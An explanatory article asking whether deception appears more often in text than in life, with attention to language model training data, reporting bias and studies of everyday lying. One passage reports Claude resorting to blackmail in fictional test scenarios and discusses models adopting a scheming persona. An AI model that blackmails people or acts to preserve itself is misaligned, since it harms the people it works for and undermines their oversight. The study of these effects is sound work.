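# Is deception overrepresented in text compared with real life?

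## The question and the argument behind it

People write about some events far more readily than others. A local paper may report that a shop assistant stole from the till, but it won't report that another gave the right change. Anyone who learned about shops only from newspapers would read about many thieves and hardly any honest assistants. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are in roughly the same position because they learn mostly from text. Some researchers and AI developers worry that the models learn too negative a view of how people or AI systems behave, or even come to behave that way themselves. Whether this worry is justified depends partly on how honest people are, which psychologists have tried to measure, and partly on how a model learns.

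### How a model learns from text

A language model learns from a body of text called its corpus. For the leading models, this is an immense number of documents from across the internet, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of what AI systems can do and what risks they pose. Developers first clean the corpus, removing duplicates and some harmful content. They then pretrain the model, which is the longest stage and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. During pretraining, the model predicts how a document continues, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the real continuation more probable. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text but has not yet been trained as an assistant.

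An invented example shows how the frequency of an event in text affects a model's predictions. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 passages in which a cashier counts out a customer's change, and in 300 of them the cashier then pockets a note. For each passage, training penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what came next. If the model gives probability p to the theft every time, its average penalty is −0.3 log p − 0.7 log(1 − p), which is smallest when p = 0.3, whatever proportion of real cashiers pocket notes.

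The same arithmetic also gives a reason to doubt the argument. A model predicts from everything that precedes the blank, including signs of what kind of document it is. Suppose 400 of the passages come from crime reports and detective stories and contain 290 of the thefts, while the other 600 come from everywhere else and contain 10. A model that can tell the two groups apart does best by predicting theft about 73% of the time in the first and under 2% of the time in the second. It can therefore learn that theft is common in crime reports and detective stories without predicting that cashiers in general are likely to steal. How well real models make this distinction has to be tested by experiment.

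Predicting text also takes some grasp of character. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a base model completing a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job. David secretly wants the job himself and gives her a lukewarm reference. To continue the story plausibly, the model needs some representation of what David wants and what he is hiding from Linda. Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, argue that pretraining teaches a model to imitate a huge number of such characters, real and fictional.

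Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it further on chosen examples, often conversations between a user and an assistant, and reward responses they like while penalising those they do not. According to Marks and colleagues, this mostly selects and refines one character, the Assistant, from the many characters the model learned in pretraining. If so, it matters which characters it learned. But they are unsure how complete this account is, and post-training could in principle undo much of what the model learned from the corpus.

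### What counts as deception

Deception is an attempt to make someone believe what the deceiver thinks is false, by lying or otherwise. Philosophers often use the word more strictly. On the traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), an attempt counts as deception only if someone ends up with a false belief. A statement can be a lie even if nobody believes it, as long as the speaker thinks it is false and intends the person addressed to believe it. The looser sense of "deception" is more practical for measurement, since surveys and experiments tend to count attempts and rarely check whether they succeed.

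Plenty of deception involves no lie. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. She replies that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. That is true, but she went on a date with him the night before. People can also deceive by wearing a police uniform when they aren't officers, or by keeping quiet at the right moment.

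White lies also count as deception. These are small lies told for politeness or convenience that the teller thinks do little harm, as when a husband says he likes a dress he finds ugly. A servant who tells a visitor "Madam is not at home" isn't deceiving the visitor if both understand it as a polite refusal, because the servant doesn't expect to be believed. A novelist who invents a swindler doesn't deceive readers either, so novels can be full of deception without being deceptive themselves.

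The number of lies counted depends heavily on what counts as a lie. In 2009 a poll for the television series *Lie to Me* estimated that the average person tells 42 lies a week, or six a day. Insurance Journal (2009) reported this alongside the view of James Mahon, the philosopher who wrote the encyclopedia entry, that strictly speaking there is far less real lying than people might think. Mahon and the pollsters could agree completely about how people behave and still report very different totals.

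Honest errors can also be mistaken for deception. A shop assistant who miscounts a customer's change hasn't deceived her, even if she leaves with a false belief about how much money she has. Language models can confuse the two as well. In *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025), a study of how well deception can show up in text across languages, a Mistral model judged whether texts were honest. It relied more on factual correctness than on the writer's intent, and often classified deceptive texts as truthful because they were logically coherent.

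Deception also differs from wrongdoing in general. A robber with a knife commits a serious crime openly, while an assistant who steals and then falsifies the receipts both commits a crime and deceives. Counting crime stories is therefore a poor way to measure deception. Non-cooperation is also distinct from deception. Someone who keeps all the money in an economics experiment, when sharing would have left everyone better off, may be selfish, but he has misled no one if he made no promises.

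These distinctions matter because people often measure one of these things and quote the result for another. For example, *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether text about AI systems affects how a model behaves, and scored models on 4,174 questions about "misalignment". Some of the questions concern deception, and others concern power-seeking or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), so a model could improve its total score without becoming more honest.

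### Four premises and a conclusion

The case for changing what models read has several steps, which people often run together:

1. Deception is uncommon in everyday life.
2. It is more common in text than in life.
3. Language models take their expectations of people, or their own conduct, from how often things appear in text.
4. The result is harmful, and developers can correct it at acceptable cost.

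So developers should correct the training data.

Any of these can be false while the others are true, and the evidence for each comes from a different place. Evidence on the first comes from psychology and economics, and includes diaries in which people record their own lies, experiments that let people cheat unobserved, and field tests with lost property. How common lying appears depends a good deal on whether lies are counted per day or per statement. A person who tells six lies a day among thousands of statements is still truthful nearly all the time.

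To test the second premise, researchers have to count deception in news, web pages and fiction, and compare it with a count from life that uses the same unit. Reporting bias, the gap between how often something happens and how often people write about it, makes the premise plausible for fraud and betrayal. The premise is less plausible for small lies. Most white lies presumably occur in everyday talk, and *AI Learns Language from Skewed Sources* points out that models learn primarily from written language and may miss how live, natural speech works. Text could easily contain too much fraud while containing too few white lies.

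Text can also be truthful without mentioning honesty. People who write recipes and repair manuals are probably trying to tell the truth, as are most people who answer questions on a plumbing forum. A count of how often text *describes* deception leaves out this ordinary truthfulness, although the model trains on it too. This doesn't refute the second premise, which is about descriptions, but it makes the third harder to take for granted.

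The third premise needs evidence about models themselves, and its two parts need different tests. Researchers can test what a model expects of people by asking it to interpret someone's behaviour and comparing its answers with those of human readers. Such tests do not always find cynicism. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, found that current assistants attribute less malice to a whistleblower than humans do. But those assistants had been through post-training, and their base models could still have a darker view of people. To test whether the text *caused* an expectation or a habit, researchers have to train otherwise identical models on different text and compare them. This is expensive, and most such experiments use fairly small models or add the text only late in training.

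The fourth premise makes two claims, one about the harm of expecting too much deception and one about what a model would lose by changing its data. Neither follows from the first three premises. Expecting too much deception might do little damage in a program that screens insurance claims, but more in one that advises people about their marriages. A model that had never read about con artists might also be easy to deceive. Tests of this premise have to measure both what a model gains and what it loses when its data changes.

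Some people already defend the conclusion. *Building Safer AI from the Ground Up* proposes using existing language models to find pretraining text that shows behaviour such as deception or power-seeking, then removing or rewriting it so that new models never learn that behaviour. This is still a hypothesis, and the paper offers a research agenda for testing it but no measured benefit. Developers already filter their corpora for other reasons, so the new element would be filtering for the moral character of the behaviour a passage depicts.

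### Depictions of AI and depictions of people

Much of the public discussion concerns a narrower worry about how text portrays AI systems. One version, which has circulated on AI safety forums, holds that alarming writing about AI spreads further online than reassuring writing, so a model trained on internet text will underestimate the chance that AI turns out benevolent, whatever that chance really is. When post-training begins, the model defaults to the character it can already imitate most fluently. If that character is a schemer posing as a helpful assistant, post-training may never fully correct it. The suggested remedy is upsampling, which here means raising the share of training text that presents AI systems as probably benevolent and their safety problems as solvable.

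The weakest step in the argument is the one from popularity to frequency. An article that a million people read is still one article, and developers remove duplicates. Popularity changes the corpus only if it leads people to write more text of the same kind, through replies, commentary and imitation. That seems likely enough, but view and share counts do not measure it.

Anthropic has offered a similar explanation for its own models. Claude had resorted to blackmail in fictional test scenarios, and in a statement quoted by The Next Web (2026), the company's researchers traced this to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute the problem partly to post-training. They think it had not prepared the model for situations in which it acts using tools, and that in those situations the model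 reverted to expectations about AIs that it had most likely learned from science fiction.

The wider worry, which the shop assistant illustrates, is about depictions of people. "Overrepresented" has a clear meaning there, because people lie at a measurable rate that text could exaggerate. But writers invented HAL 9000 and the Terminator long before anyone could observe how a capable AI assistant behaves, so there was no real rate for them to exaggerate. The main complaint about those stories is that they set a bad example, and it would stand even if some future AI systems turned out to be just as treacherous.

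Replacing every sinister robot in a training corpus with a kindly one may do little to change a model's view of people. Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, trained copies of the open model Qwen3-32B on matched sets of artificial documents built from the same 1,625 scenarios of people using AI. The sets differed in the main motive they gave those users, such as helping or exploiting others. Copies trained on the exploitative set reported less trust in people at large, including people who had nothing to do with chatbots. Training on discussions of misaligned AI, meaning AI that acts against its developers' intentions, did not reproduce these effects.

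However, the experiment differs from the example of the newspaper and the thieving assistant. Kumar and colleagues' documents describe exploitation as users' main motive, either as an established finding or as an assumption, whereas a local paper's report of a theft contains no claim about how common theft is. A model may readily learn a bleak generalisation about people that is stated in its training text, yet not infer it from thousands of separate bleak stories.

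## What it means for deception to be overrepresented in text

Text overrepresents something that makes up a larger share of what people write about than of what happens. The overrepresentation ratio is the share in text divided by the share in life. If people break 5% of their promises, and 10% of the promises in a corpus end up broken, the ratio for broken promises is 2. A ratio of 1 means the text matches life. If the ratio is below 1, someone who knew people only from the text would think them more reliable than they are.

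### Counting the same thing on both sides

The ratio means little unless both shares use the same unit, and even one study can report lying in several units. For *Lying in Everyday Life* (1996), DePaulo, Kashy and colleagues asked 77 college students to keep a week's diary of every lie they told and every social interaction that lasted ten minutes or more. As far as the researchers knew, earlier diary studies had counted lies but not the opportunities to tell them. The students told about two lies a day, or roughly 31 for every 100 interactions. They lied to 38% of the people they dealt with one to one, and all but one student told at least one lie during the week.

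Suppose someone reads 100 short stories and finds a lie in 60 of them. Lying looks almost twice as common in fiction as in life if that 60% is compared with the 31% of conversations that contained a lie, but less common if it is compared with the 99% of students who lied during the week. Both comparisons are bad, because a short story is neither a conversation nor a week of someone's life. It would be fairer to compare the diaries with the share of conversations in the stories that contain a lie. The count would also have to follow the diaries' rules, which left out conversations shorter than ten minutes unless they contained a lie.

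Deception can make up a smaller share of a text collection when it is counted by word instead of by statement. *When lies are mostly truthful* (2025) collected 2,084 truthful and deceptive statements about 11 kinds of event and found that lies made up, on average, 32% of the words in the deceptive ones. A collection with equal numbers of honest and deceptive statements like these would be 50% deceptive by statement but only about 17% deceptive by word.

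The unit also limits how large the ratio can get. The share in text cannot exceed 100%, so if 31% of real-life interactions contain a lie, the ratio for interactions cannot go above about 3.2. If 7% of real-life statements are lies, the ratio for statements can reach about 14. A ratio of 3 would therefore be close to the maximum for interactions but fairly modest for statements.

Honest acts are easy to undercount too. People mostly write "told the truth" when there was some doubt about it, so a researcher who compared counts of "lied" and "told the truth" in a corpus would miss many ordinary honest statements. The number of lies in a text should be measured against *all* the statements people make in it, including a character's remark that dinner is ready.

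### Text about deception and text that deceives

A corpus can contain deception in three ways. Text can mention deception, as a dictionary does in its entry for "swindle". It can depict a deceptive act, real or invented, as a court report or a spy novel does. Or it can be deceptive itself, like a phishing email or a review of a hotel the writer never visited.

Searching for keywords such as "lie" mainly finds mentions of deception. A phishing email that asks the reader to confirm a password is unlikely to contain the word. The sentence "He told her the car had never been in an accident" depicts a lie if the previous chapter described the accident, but the sentence alone doesn't show this.

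Each kind of content also needs its own comparison with real life. Depictions can be compared with how often people deceive each other, and deceptive texts with how often people deceive when they speak or write. Mentions are most naturally compared with how often people talk about deception, which may have little to do with how often they deceive.

Deceptive text is probably the hardest of these to count, because a good fake looks honest. *Estimating the Prevalence of Deception in Online Review Communities* (Ott, Cardie and Hancock, 2012) illustrates this with two positive reviews of the Hilton Chicago, one honest and one fake. Reliable labels for real reviews are hard to get, so for an earlier detector, researchers combined honest reviews from the web with fakes they commissioned through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs.

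Tripadvisor received 31.1 million reviews in 2024, and about 8% of them were fakes, as NBC DFW reports in *Here's how many fake reviews Tripadvisor found on its website in 2024*. That was more than twice the number the company had detected in 2022, but its detection system had also improved, so fakes may not have become twice as common. The 8% is also a share of submissions, whereas a training corpus contains only what a web crawler could copy. Tripadvisor (2025) rejected 7.3% of submissions automatically and sent another 4.9% to moderators, so many of the fakes probably never appeared on the site, though nobody knows how many undetected ones did.

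A fake review that goes undetected describes a guest enjoying a clean room and a good breakfast, so it adds both to the deceptive text in the corpus and to the apparently honest behaviour that the corpus describes.

### Why "murdered" is more common than "hugged"

*Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) provides the best-known evidence that text is a poor guide to how often things happen. It was written for researchers who tried to extract common-sense knowledge from text, often assuming that claims which appear more often are more likely to be true. One of its cautionary examples is Cyc, a hand-built database of general knowledge, which once inferred that everyone born before 1900 was famous because it only had entries for famous people from that period.

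Gordon and Van Durme used Google's counts of words and short phrases in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. "Murdered" appeared 2.84 million times, compared with 725,000 for "breathed", 610,000 for "hugged" and 169,000 for "exhaled". "Was late" appeared about 369,000 times, roughly 15 times as often as "was on time", which appeared about 24,000 times.

Governments keep statistics on crashes but not on hugs, so Gordon and Van Durme compared mentions of crashes with US transport figures for 2006. The last column shows the number of mentions per crash.

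| Vehicle | Miles per crash | Crashes | Mentions in web text | Mentions per crash |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Car | 387,562 | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 122,209 | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Aeroplane | 79,746,988 | 83 | 603,933 | 7,276 |

Per mile travelled, motorcycles crashed about 650 times as often as aeroplanes, yet the web text mentioned plane crashes more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes. Plane crashes also received about 18,000 times as many mentions per crash as car crashes. Mentions per crash are only a rough guide, since web pages also discuss crashes from other years and countries, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

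Gordon and Van Durme's explanation has two parts. People leave out what their audience can already assume, in line with the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim that a speaker should be as informative as necessary and no more. For example, they rarely mention that a man has two legs, but they would mention it if he had one. People also report what they and their audience care about, even when it is unsurprising. A report on forest fires in California will give the number of homes destroyed but probably not the number of chipmunks killed. Being unusual isn't enough to get something reported, since hardly anyone writes about a scratch on somebody's left arm.

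On this account, we would expect people to write about some kinds of deception much more than others. A large fraud is unexpected and important, so people would write about it a lot. In DePaulo and colleagues' diary study, one person told a woman that her muffins were the best ever. If that was a lie, it was neither surprising nor important, and it would probably never have been written down without the diary.

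Reporting bias can also favour good news. "Won the race" appeared more than six times as often as "lost the race" in the web text, although most races have at least as many losers as winners. Gordon and Van Durme point out that the bias also varies by genre, since sports pages overreport matches relative to crimes and other publications overreport other subjects. A ratio for newspapers is therefore weak evidence of the ratio for a whole training corpus.

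However, counting words is different from counting events. "Murdered" can refer to a real killing, an invented one, a killing that never happened or a heavy defeat at football. A search for "hugged" can miss a hug described as "gave her a squeeze". A thousand occurrences of a word can also refer to a single event.

Gordon and Van Durme's results show how much the method of counting matters. Besides the web counts, they used Knext, a program that extracts general claims such as "a person may hug a person" from a different collection of books, news, blogs and encyclopedia articles. Knext extracted more claims about breathing than about murder, roughly 41,000 to 17,000, partly because it discarded claims about murder that did not include a victim. But lateness now outnumbered punctuality by more than 2,000 to 1. So the web counts are good evidence that frequencies in text can be badly distorted,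 but they don't provide an estimate of how far text exaggerates murder, let alone lying.

### Honesty that goes without saying

Facts that people leave unstated can still affect what they write. "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that the speaker has two legs, and a reader could learn from enough such sentences that people normally have two legs. Gordon and Van Durme suggest looking for such presuppositions, and for sentences in which an expectation fails, such as "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break," which implies that dropped glasses often break. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) similarly says that writers often presuppose common-sense facts rather than state them.

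The same applies to honesty. "I asked a woman for directions and found the station five minutes later" depicts an honest answer without calling it one. "He lied to me, and I'd known him for years" reports a lie but also implies that people expect old friends to tell the truth. The outrage in a news story about a carer who stole suggests that carers don't usually steal. A count of deceptive acts would include the friend and the carer but leave out what both examples imply about everyone else.

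Praise is less helpful than it might seem. Anderson et al. (2024) studied what people think deserves moral praise and concluded, in the words of their title, that *Praise is for actions that are neither expected nor required*. Giving a customer the right change is both expected and required, so few people will praise a cashier for it. Explicit praise for honesty can even suggest that dishonesty is normal, since someone who writes about "an honest estate agent" may be implying that other estate agents are dishonest.

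Presuppositions can correct only some of the bias in text. Gordon and Van Durme note that even when people refer to a plane in passing, they write "plane that crashed" far more often than "plane that landed". Presuppositions also reflect what people expect, and those expectations could be wrong. How much of this bias language models learn from their training text, and whether they reduce or amplify it, is a separate question.

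### How selective reporting changes a share

A simple formula connects the share of deception in life with its share in text. Let d be the share of acts that are deceptive, and suppose people are w times as likely to write about a deceptive act as about an honest one. If they write about a fraction r of honest acts, they write about a fraction wr of deceptive ones. The deceptive share of the acts in text is then dwr / (dwr + (1 − d)r), and since r cancels,

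share in text = dw / (dw + 1 − d).

If d is 7%, roughly the share of communication that consisted of lies in a large diary study, and w is 5, then deceptive acts make up 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.93), or about 27%, of the acts in text. The overrepresentation ratio is then 3.9. About nine in ten of the lies in the study were white lies. If white lies count as honest, d falls to 0.7% and the share in text to about 3.4%. The ratio rises to 4.9, but the picture of people in text is much less bleak.

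The value w = 5 is illustrative, and nobody has measured w for deception in a training corpus, but one study suggests that a number this size is at least not absurd. For *Morality in everyday life* (2014), Hofmann, Wisneski and colleagues texted 1,252 adults in the United States and Canada at random times to ask about moral and immoral acts in the past hour. People reported committing about three moral acts for every immoral one. Among acts they had only heard about, there were about 2.5 immoral acts for every moral one, according to *Using Smartphones to Track Our Everyday Moral Judgments* (2014), a news report on the study. If both figures were accurate, immoral acts would be about 7.5 times as likely to be passed on as moral ones.

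People may flatter themselves when they report their own behaviour, but that probably doesn't explain the whole result. The morality researcher Koleva points out in *Some good news about everyday moral life* that participants also reported *receiving* more moral than immoral acts. Koleva puts the ratio for hearsay at about two, which would reduce the estimate from 7.5 to 6. The bigger problem is that we can't get a value of w for lies in text from this study, because it covered immoral acts in general, including smoking in a car full of children, and people heard about them in all sorts of ways.

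The formula is simpler in terms of odds. With d = 7%, the odds of deception in life are 7 to 93, and multiplying by w = 5 gives odds of 35 to 93 in text. Nimark (2013), in *Man-Bites-Dog Business Cycles*, derives the general version from Bayes' rule, which describes how to update a probability on new evidence. Nimark studies news that is more likely to appear when an event is unusual, such as a television segment on the shares whose prices moved most that day. A viewer who took those shares as typical would think the stock market far more volatile than it is.

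This also means that a reader who knows w can undo the bias by dividing the odds in text by w. A viewer who knows how the programme picks its shares need not be misled, and can even learn something from a share's absence. Overrepresentation in text therefore leads to a false belief only if the reader, human or machine, fails to correct for how the text came about.

The number w combines several reasons for writing about something. Ciccone and Rusche (2025), in *Reporting Big News, Missing the Big Picture?*, separated two of them by studying a case where the truth is public. Between 2017 and 2024, Germany's main stock index, the DAX, rose by about 4 points a day on average. It fell by about 10.5 points on average on days when the country's most-watched nightly news reported it, and rose by about 10 on other days. Half of this gap came from a preference for bad news. The other half came from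 a preference for large movements in either direction, because the largest movements were more often falls.

Something similar could be true of deception. Perhaps journalists cover a billion-pound fraud mainly because of the amount of money, and would give as much space to someone who found a billion pounds and handed it in. Large frauds may also be more common than honest acts on the same scale. If both are true, text could overrepresent deception even if writers have no special interest in dishonesty.

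### Lies that nobody discovers

The formula assumes that writers know which acts were deceptive, but by definition the victims of successful deception don't know about it. Suppose that only one lie in five is discovered, and that people believe the rest are honest and write about them as often as they write about honest acts. With d = 7% and w = 5, the contribution from acts described as deceptive falls from 0.35 to 0.35 × 0.2 = 0.07. The hidden lies add 0.07 × 0.8 = 0.056 to the apparently honest acts. The share of acts in text that are described as deceptive is then 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.93 + 0.056), or about 6.6%.

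That is slightly below the true 7%. Writers still favor the lies they know about by a factor of five, but they miss enough lies to cancel the effect. More generally, if deception is fairly rare, the two effects roughly cancel when one lie in w comes to light.

The discovery rate of one in five is also illustrative, though it has some support. In DePaulo and colleagues' study, students said after their diary week that 23% of their lies had been discovered, and 70 people from the local community said 15%. Both groups were unsure about many other lies, and some may have been discovered later. But people rarely publish the lies they discover, so the share of everyday lies that reach text as lies must be far smaller than one in five, although most ordinary truths never reach text either.

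Fraud by large companies is a better documented case. In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) estimated how much fraud goes undetected by studying former clients of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after the Enron scandal. These companies faced new auditors and suspicious journalists, and more of their existing frauds were exposed than at comparable firms. If fraud had been equally common in both groups beforehand, the difference shows how much normally stays hidden. Dyck and colleagues estimate that only about a third of corporate frauds are detected in normal times, and that about 10% of large listed US firms commit securities fraud in a given year. Most of the cases were settled out of court, so "fraud" here means alleged fraud. The true detection rate could be lower than a third, because the closer scrutiny may also have missed some frauds.

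With these figures in the formula, text matches the true rate of fraud only if people write about an exposed firm a little over three times as often as about an honest one. A major scandal easily gets that much coverage, so text probably overrepresents corporate fraud of that kind. This is less clear for minor misstatements in a company's accounts, which may interest only the auditors.

Hidden fraud can also be missing from a count of texts that depict deception but present in a count of texts that deceive. While a company is successfully falsifying its accounts, no article depicts the fraud, but anyone can download the company's deceptive annual report. Removing crime stories from a corpus would not remove that report.

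The argument applies only to writers who have to find out whether someone lied. Novelists know about every lie their characters tell, so nothing cancels the bias and the share goes back to 27% if w is still 5. Liars also know about their own lies, and some write memoirs or post anonymous confessions online.

### Hard cases

Suppose that journalists write 1,000 articles about a single fraud and one article about each of 1,000 honest firms. Half of the articles are then about fraud, but only about 0.1% of the firms are fraudulent. Gordon and Van Durme suggest giving less weight to repetition, partly because of cases like the film *True Lies*, whose title led Knext to output the claim that lies may be true. Their suggestion makes sense for someone using text to estimate how common fraud is. But a language model trains on each of the 1,000 articles, and removing duplicates will not help much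 if different journalists wrote them. Someone studying what a model has been exposed to should count the articles, and someone asking what a careful reader could conclude from them should count the firms. The difference between the two counts is also worth reporting.

How deceptive a novel built on one lie is depends on what is counted. Suppose a man turns up at a farm claiming to be the owner's long-lost son, and lives there for 400 pages before anyone finds out. If the unit is the whole story, the novel is 100% deceptive. Nearly every conversation he has with the family also depends on the lie, but most of his individual statements could still be true, since he also talks about the weather and the sheep. No single figure is correct, but the count from real life should follow the same rule as the count from the novel. If every breakfast with the false son counts as deceptive, then so does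 every breakfast at which a real husband conceals an affair.

Almost any keyword filter for deception would flag a manual on preventing fraud, which may mention fraud on every page and describe dozens of tricks, some from real cases and some made up for training. Yet the manual is presumably honest, and much of its advice, such as checking an invoice against the order, describes honest people doing their jobs. The tricks can reasonably count as depictions of deception, with the invented ones counted separately, but if the manual uses the word "fraud" 500 times, those uses shouldn't be counted as 500 frauds. A sentence such as "most refund requests are genuine" would count as a mention of honesty at most, although it gives the reader the base rate that crime reports leave out.

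## How often people lie, cheat and cooperate in everyday life

Nearly everyone lies occasionally, but most of what people tell each other is true. The rate of dishonesty can range from below 1% to 99%, depending on what researchers count.

### Diaries of everyday lies

The diary study by DePaulo and colleagues is still the usual starting point for estimating how often people lie. Its participants were 77 students and 70 people aged 18 to 71 from the local community. The community members recorded about one lie a day, half the students' daily rate, and 20 lies for every 100 social interactions. Six of them recorded no lies all week.

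Participants had to record as a lie every intentional attempt to mislead someone, however small, including attempts that used no words. The only lie they could leave out was answering "fine" to a routine "How are you?" To make lies easier to admit, the researchers kept the diaries anonymous, let participants write "rather not say" instead of describing a lie, and explained that they neither condoned nor condemned lying.

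Most of the lies were minor. On a scale from 1 (trivial) to 9 (serious), the average was 3.3 for the students and 3.1 for the community group, and participants said they would tell more than 70% of the lies again. In both groups, about a quarter of the lies made the person's feelings or opinions seem more positive than they were, while 3% or fewer made them seem more negative. People lied for their own benefit about twice as often as for someone else's, but more often to avoid embarrassment or disapproval than to gain money or convenience. Lies meant to hurt or annoy someone made up less than 1% of the students' lies and 2.4% of the community group's.

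The two groups were small, and the students were all taking an introductory psychology course. *The Prevalence of Lying in America* (Serota, Levine and Boster, 2010) reports that later diary studies were even smaller, with averages from 0.59 to 1.58 lies a day. The lowest figure came from 25 people who recorded only interactions of at least ten minutes. When the same researchers lowered the minimum to five minutes for another 25 people, the average was 0.90. In a 2026 study, college students reported an average of 1.5 lies in the previous 24 hours.

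### A few people tell most of the lies

Serota and colleagues found that most people don't tell the one or two lies a day that these averages suggest. In an online survey, they asked 1,000 US adults how many lies they had told in the past 24 hours, counting separately those told to family, friends, business contacts, acquaintances and strangers. The average was 1.65 lies, in line with the diaries, but 59.9% of people reported none. Just 5.3% of the sample accounted for half of the reported lies, and one person reported 53.

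Those 5.3% were 53 people who averaged 15.6 lies each. Without them, the average falls from 1.65 to about 0.87. About three-quarters of the sample reported one lie or none, which is fewer than the overall average. When a few people tell most of the lies, most people are more honest than average. This may partly explain why DePaulo and colleagues' participants typically said that they lied less than other people their age, though some of them may also have been flattering themselves.

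The average is still the right number for estimating what share of all communication is dishonest, because that estimate has to include the heavy liars. But it describes a typical person poorly and is a poor guide to how far to trust a stranger.

A one-day survey can't distinguish a habitual liar from someone having an unusually dishonest day, so Serota, Timothy Levine and Tony Docan-Morgan had 632 people report their lies every day for 91 days. The participants were students, according to BBC Science Focus' *How to catch a pathological liar in the act*. About three-quarters of them consistently told zero to two lies a day, while about 6% averaged more than six, UAB News (2021) reports. The top 1% averaged 17 a day, according to UW-La Crosse's *How often do people lie?* (2024).

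These figures imply that the top 1% told about 8% of all the lies, compared with 23% for the top 1% in the one-day survey. The samples differed, but a one-day survey would probably exaggerate the concentration anyway, because some of the people who lie most on a given day usually lie less. UW-La Crosse notes that even people who were usually honest lied more than normal on some days.

Serious lies seem to be more concentrated among prolific liars than white lies are. In another study by Serota and Levine, prolific liars told about six white lies a day and everyone else told about one, according to Oakland University. Prolific liars also told almost three big lies a day, such as lies about where they had been or whether they loved someone, while everyone else told about one a week, a ratio of roughly 20 to 1.

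The pattern also appears outside the United States. Bushwick reports in *Big Liars Are Truthful about Lying* that, of more than 500 psychology students in Amsterdam, 41% said they told no lies and 8% said they told six or more a day. Zvi, Serota and Levine write in *Does the Dark Triad Influence the Nature and Frequency of Lying?*, a study of 622 Israelis, that researchers have now confirmed the pattern across cultures.

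### What the 7% is a share of

In the 91-day study, lies made up 7% of the participants' total communication. "Communication" could mean sentences, messages or whole conversations. The participants reported 116,366 lies, which is about two per person per day if few people skipped days. If two lies are 7% of a person's daily communication, the total is about 29 items a day. Most people say far more than 29 sentences a day, so the 7% is probably a share of conversations and other exchanges, including short ones.

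This would also explain why 7% is so much lower than the 31 lies per 100 interactions that DePaulo and colleagues' students reported. Those students also averaged about two lies a day, but they recorded fewer than seven interactions a day, mostly because they left out honest conversations shorter than ten minutes. The two groups seem to have lied equally often, and the percentages differ because the researchers divided by different totals.

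Lies must make up far less than 7% of individual statements. For example, two lies in a day of 1,000 statements would be 0.2%.

Most lies also occur in conversations that include true statements. In *A Qualitative Study of Truthful, Deceptive, and Mixed Interactions* (Cacuci, Masip and Visu-Petra, 2026), 30 Romanians, 27 of them women, described true and false things they had told people over one to two weeks. Of the 223 lies they described, 191 came from conversations in which they also reported saying something true. Lies made up 17% of everything the participants described, but that isn't a rate of lying, because the researchers asked for at least one example of each kind from any conversation that contained it, and people don't write down every true thing they say.

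Participants in the 91-day study classed 88.6% of their lies as white lies and the rest as big ones. Big lies therefore made up about 0.8% of communication. The average participant told roughly one every four days, and a typical participant presumably told fewer. The most common reasons participants gave for lying were to avoid other people (21% of lies) and to joke or play a prank (20%). Only 9% of the lies were for personal gain, and 2% were meant to hurt someone. Without the jokes and pranks, lies would fall from 7% to about 5.6% of communication.

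People may also lie less in writing than in speech. Serota and colleagues describe a small diary study of students in which the rate of lying was highest on the phone and lowest in email. The University of Oregon's *Are people lying more with social media and smartphones?* reports that a larger study of 250 people also found the most lies per interaction in live conversations that leave no record. Private emails are very different from the public web pages that make up much of a training corpus, but these results are some reason to expect fewer everyday lies in text than in speech.

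### Cheating when nobody can check

Diaries only work if people admit to lying, so economists and psychologists have also designed experiments that don't depend on admissions. In a typical one, a participant rolls a die in private, reports the number and receives that many dollars. Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond point out in *Preferences for Truth-telling* (2019) that researchers can't tell whether any one person lied, but they can draw conclusions about a group.

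The calculation is simplest for a coin flip. Suppose 100 people each flip a fair coin, and everyone who reports heads wins a prize. About 50 should get tails. If 65 people report heads, about 15 of the 50 who got tails probably lied, which is 30%. The 50 who got heads had no reason to lie, so only about 15% of all the reports are false. The method needs large groups, since luck can produce a few extra heads.

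Researchers can estimate how many people lie about a die roll by counting how many report a one. Nobody gains by falsely reporting the lowest number, so those who report it presumably rolled it. If everyone were honest, about 16.7% would report a one. If only 8% do, about 52% of the people who rolled a one must have reported something higher. People who rolled a one had the most to gain from lying, so 52% is an upper limit on the share of liars in the whole group.

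In *The Truth About Lies* (2019), Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig combined 565 experiments that used these and two other tasks. The percentages in the table are averages from the experiments where they could estimate how many people lied.

| Task | How a participant can cheat | Share who lied |
|---|---|---:|
| Sender–receiver game | Give another participant false advice about which option pays better | 51% |
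| Die roll | Report a higher number | 52% at most |
| Number puzzles | Claim to have solved more puzzles | 48% |
| Coin flip | Report the winning side after getting the losing one | 30% |

Many of the people who lied could have taken more. In the puzzle experiments, participants claimed credit for only about 17% of the puzzles they had failed to solve, and some of those claims may have been honest mistakes. Abeler and colleagues combined data from 90 studies with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries and concluded that people lie "surprisingly little". On average, participants gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying, and they were similarly honest when the stakes were up to 500 times higher.

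A common explanation is that people want the money but also want to think of themselves as honest. The evidence on excuses fits this explanation. *The science of honesty* (Shalvi, Levine and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which people lied more when they could roll the die three times but had to report the first roll. A six on the second roll didn't count, but reporting it apparently felt less dishonest than inventing a number. In another study, two or more people had to lie together to benefit, and about a fifth of them lied as much as they could.

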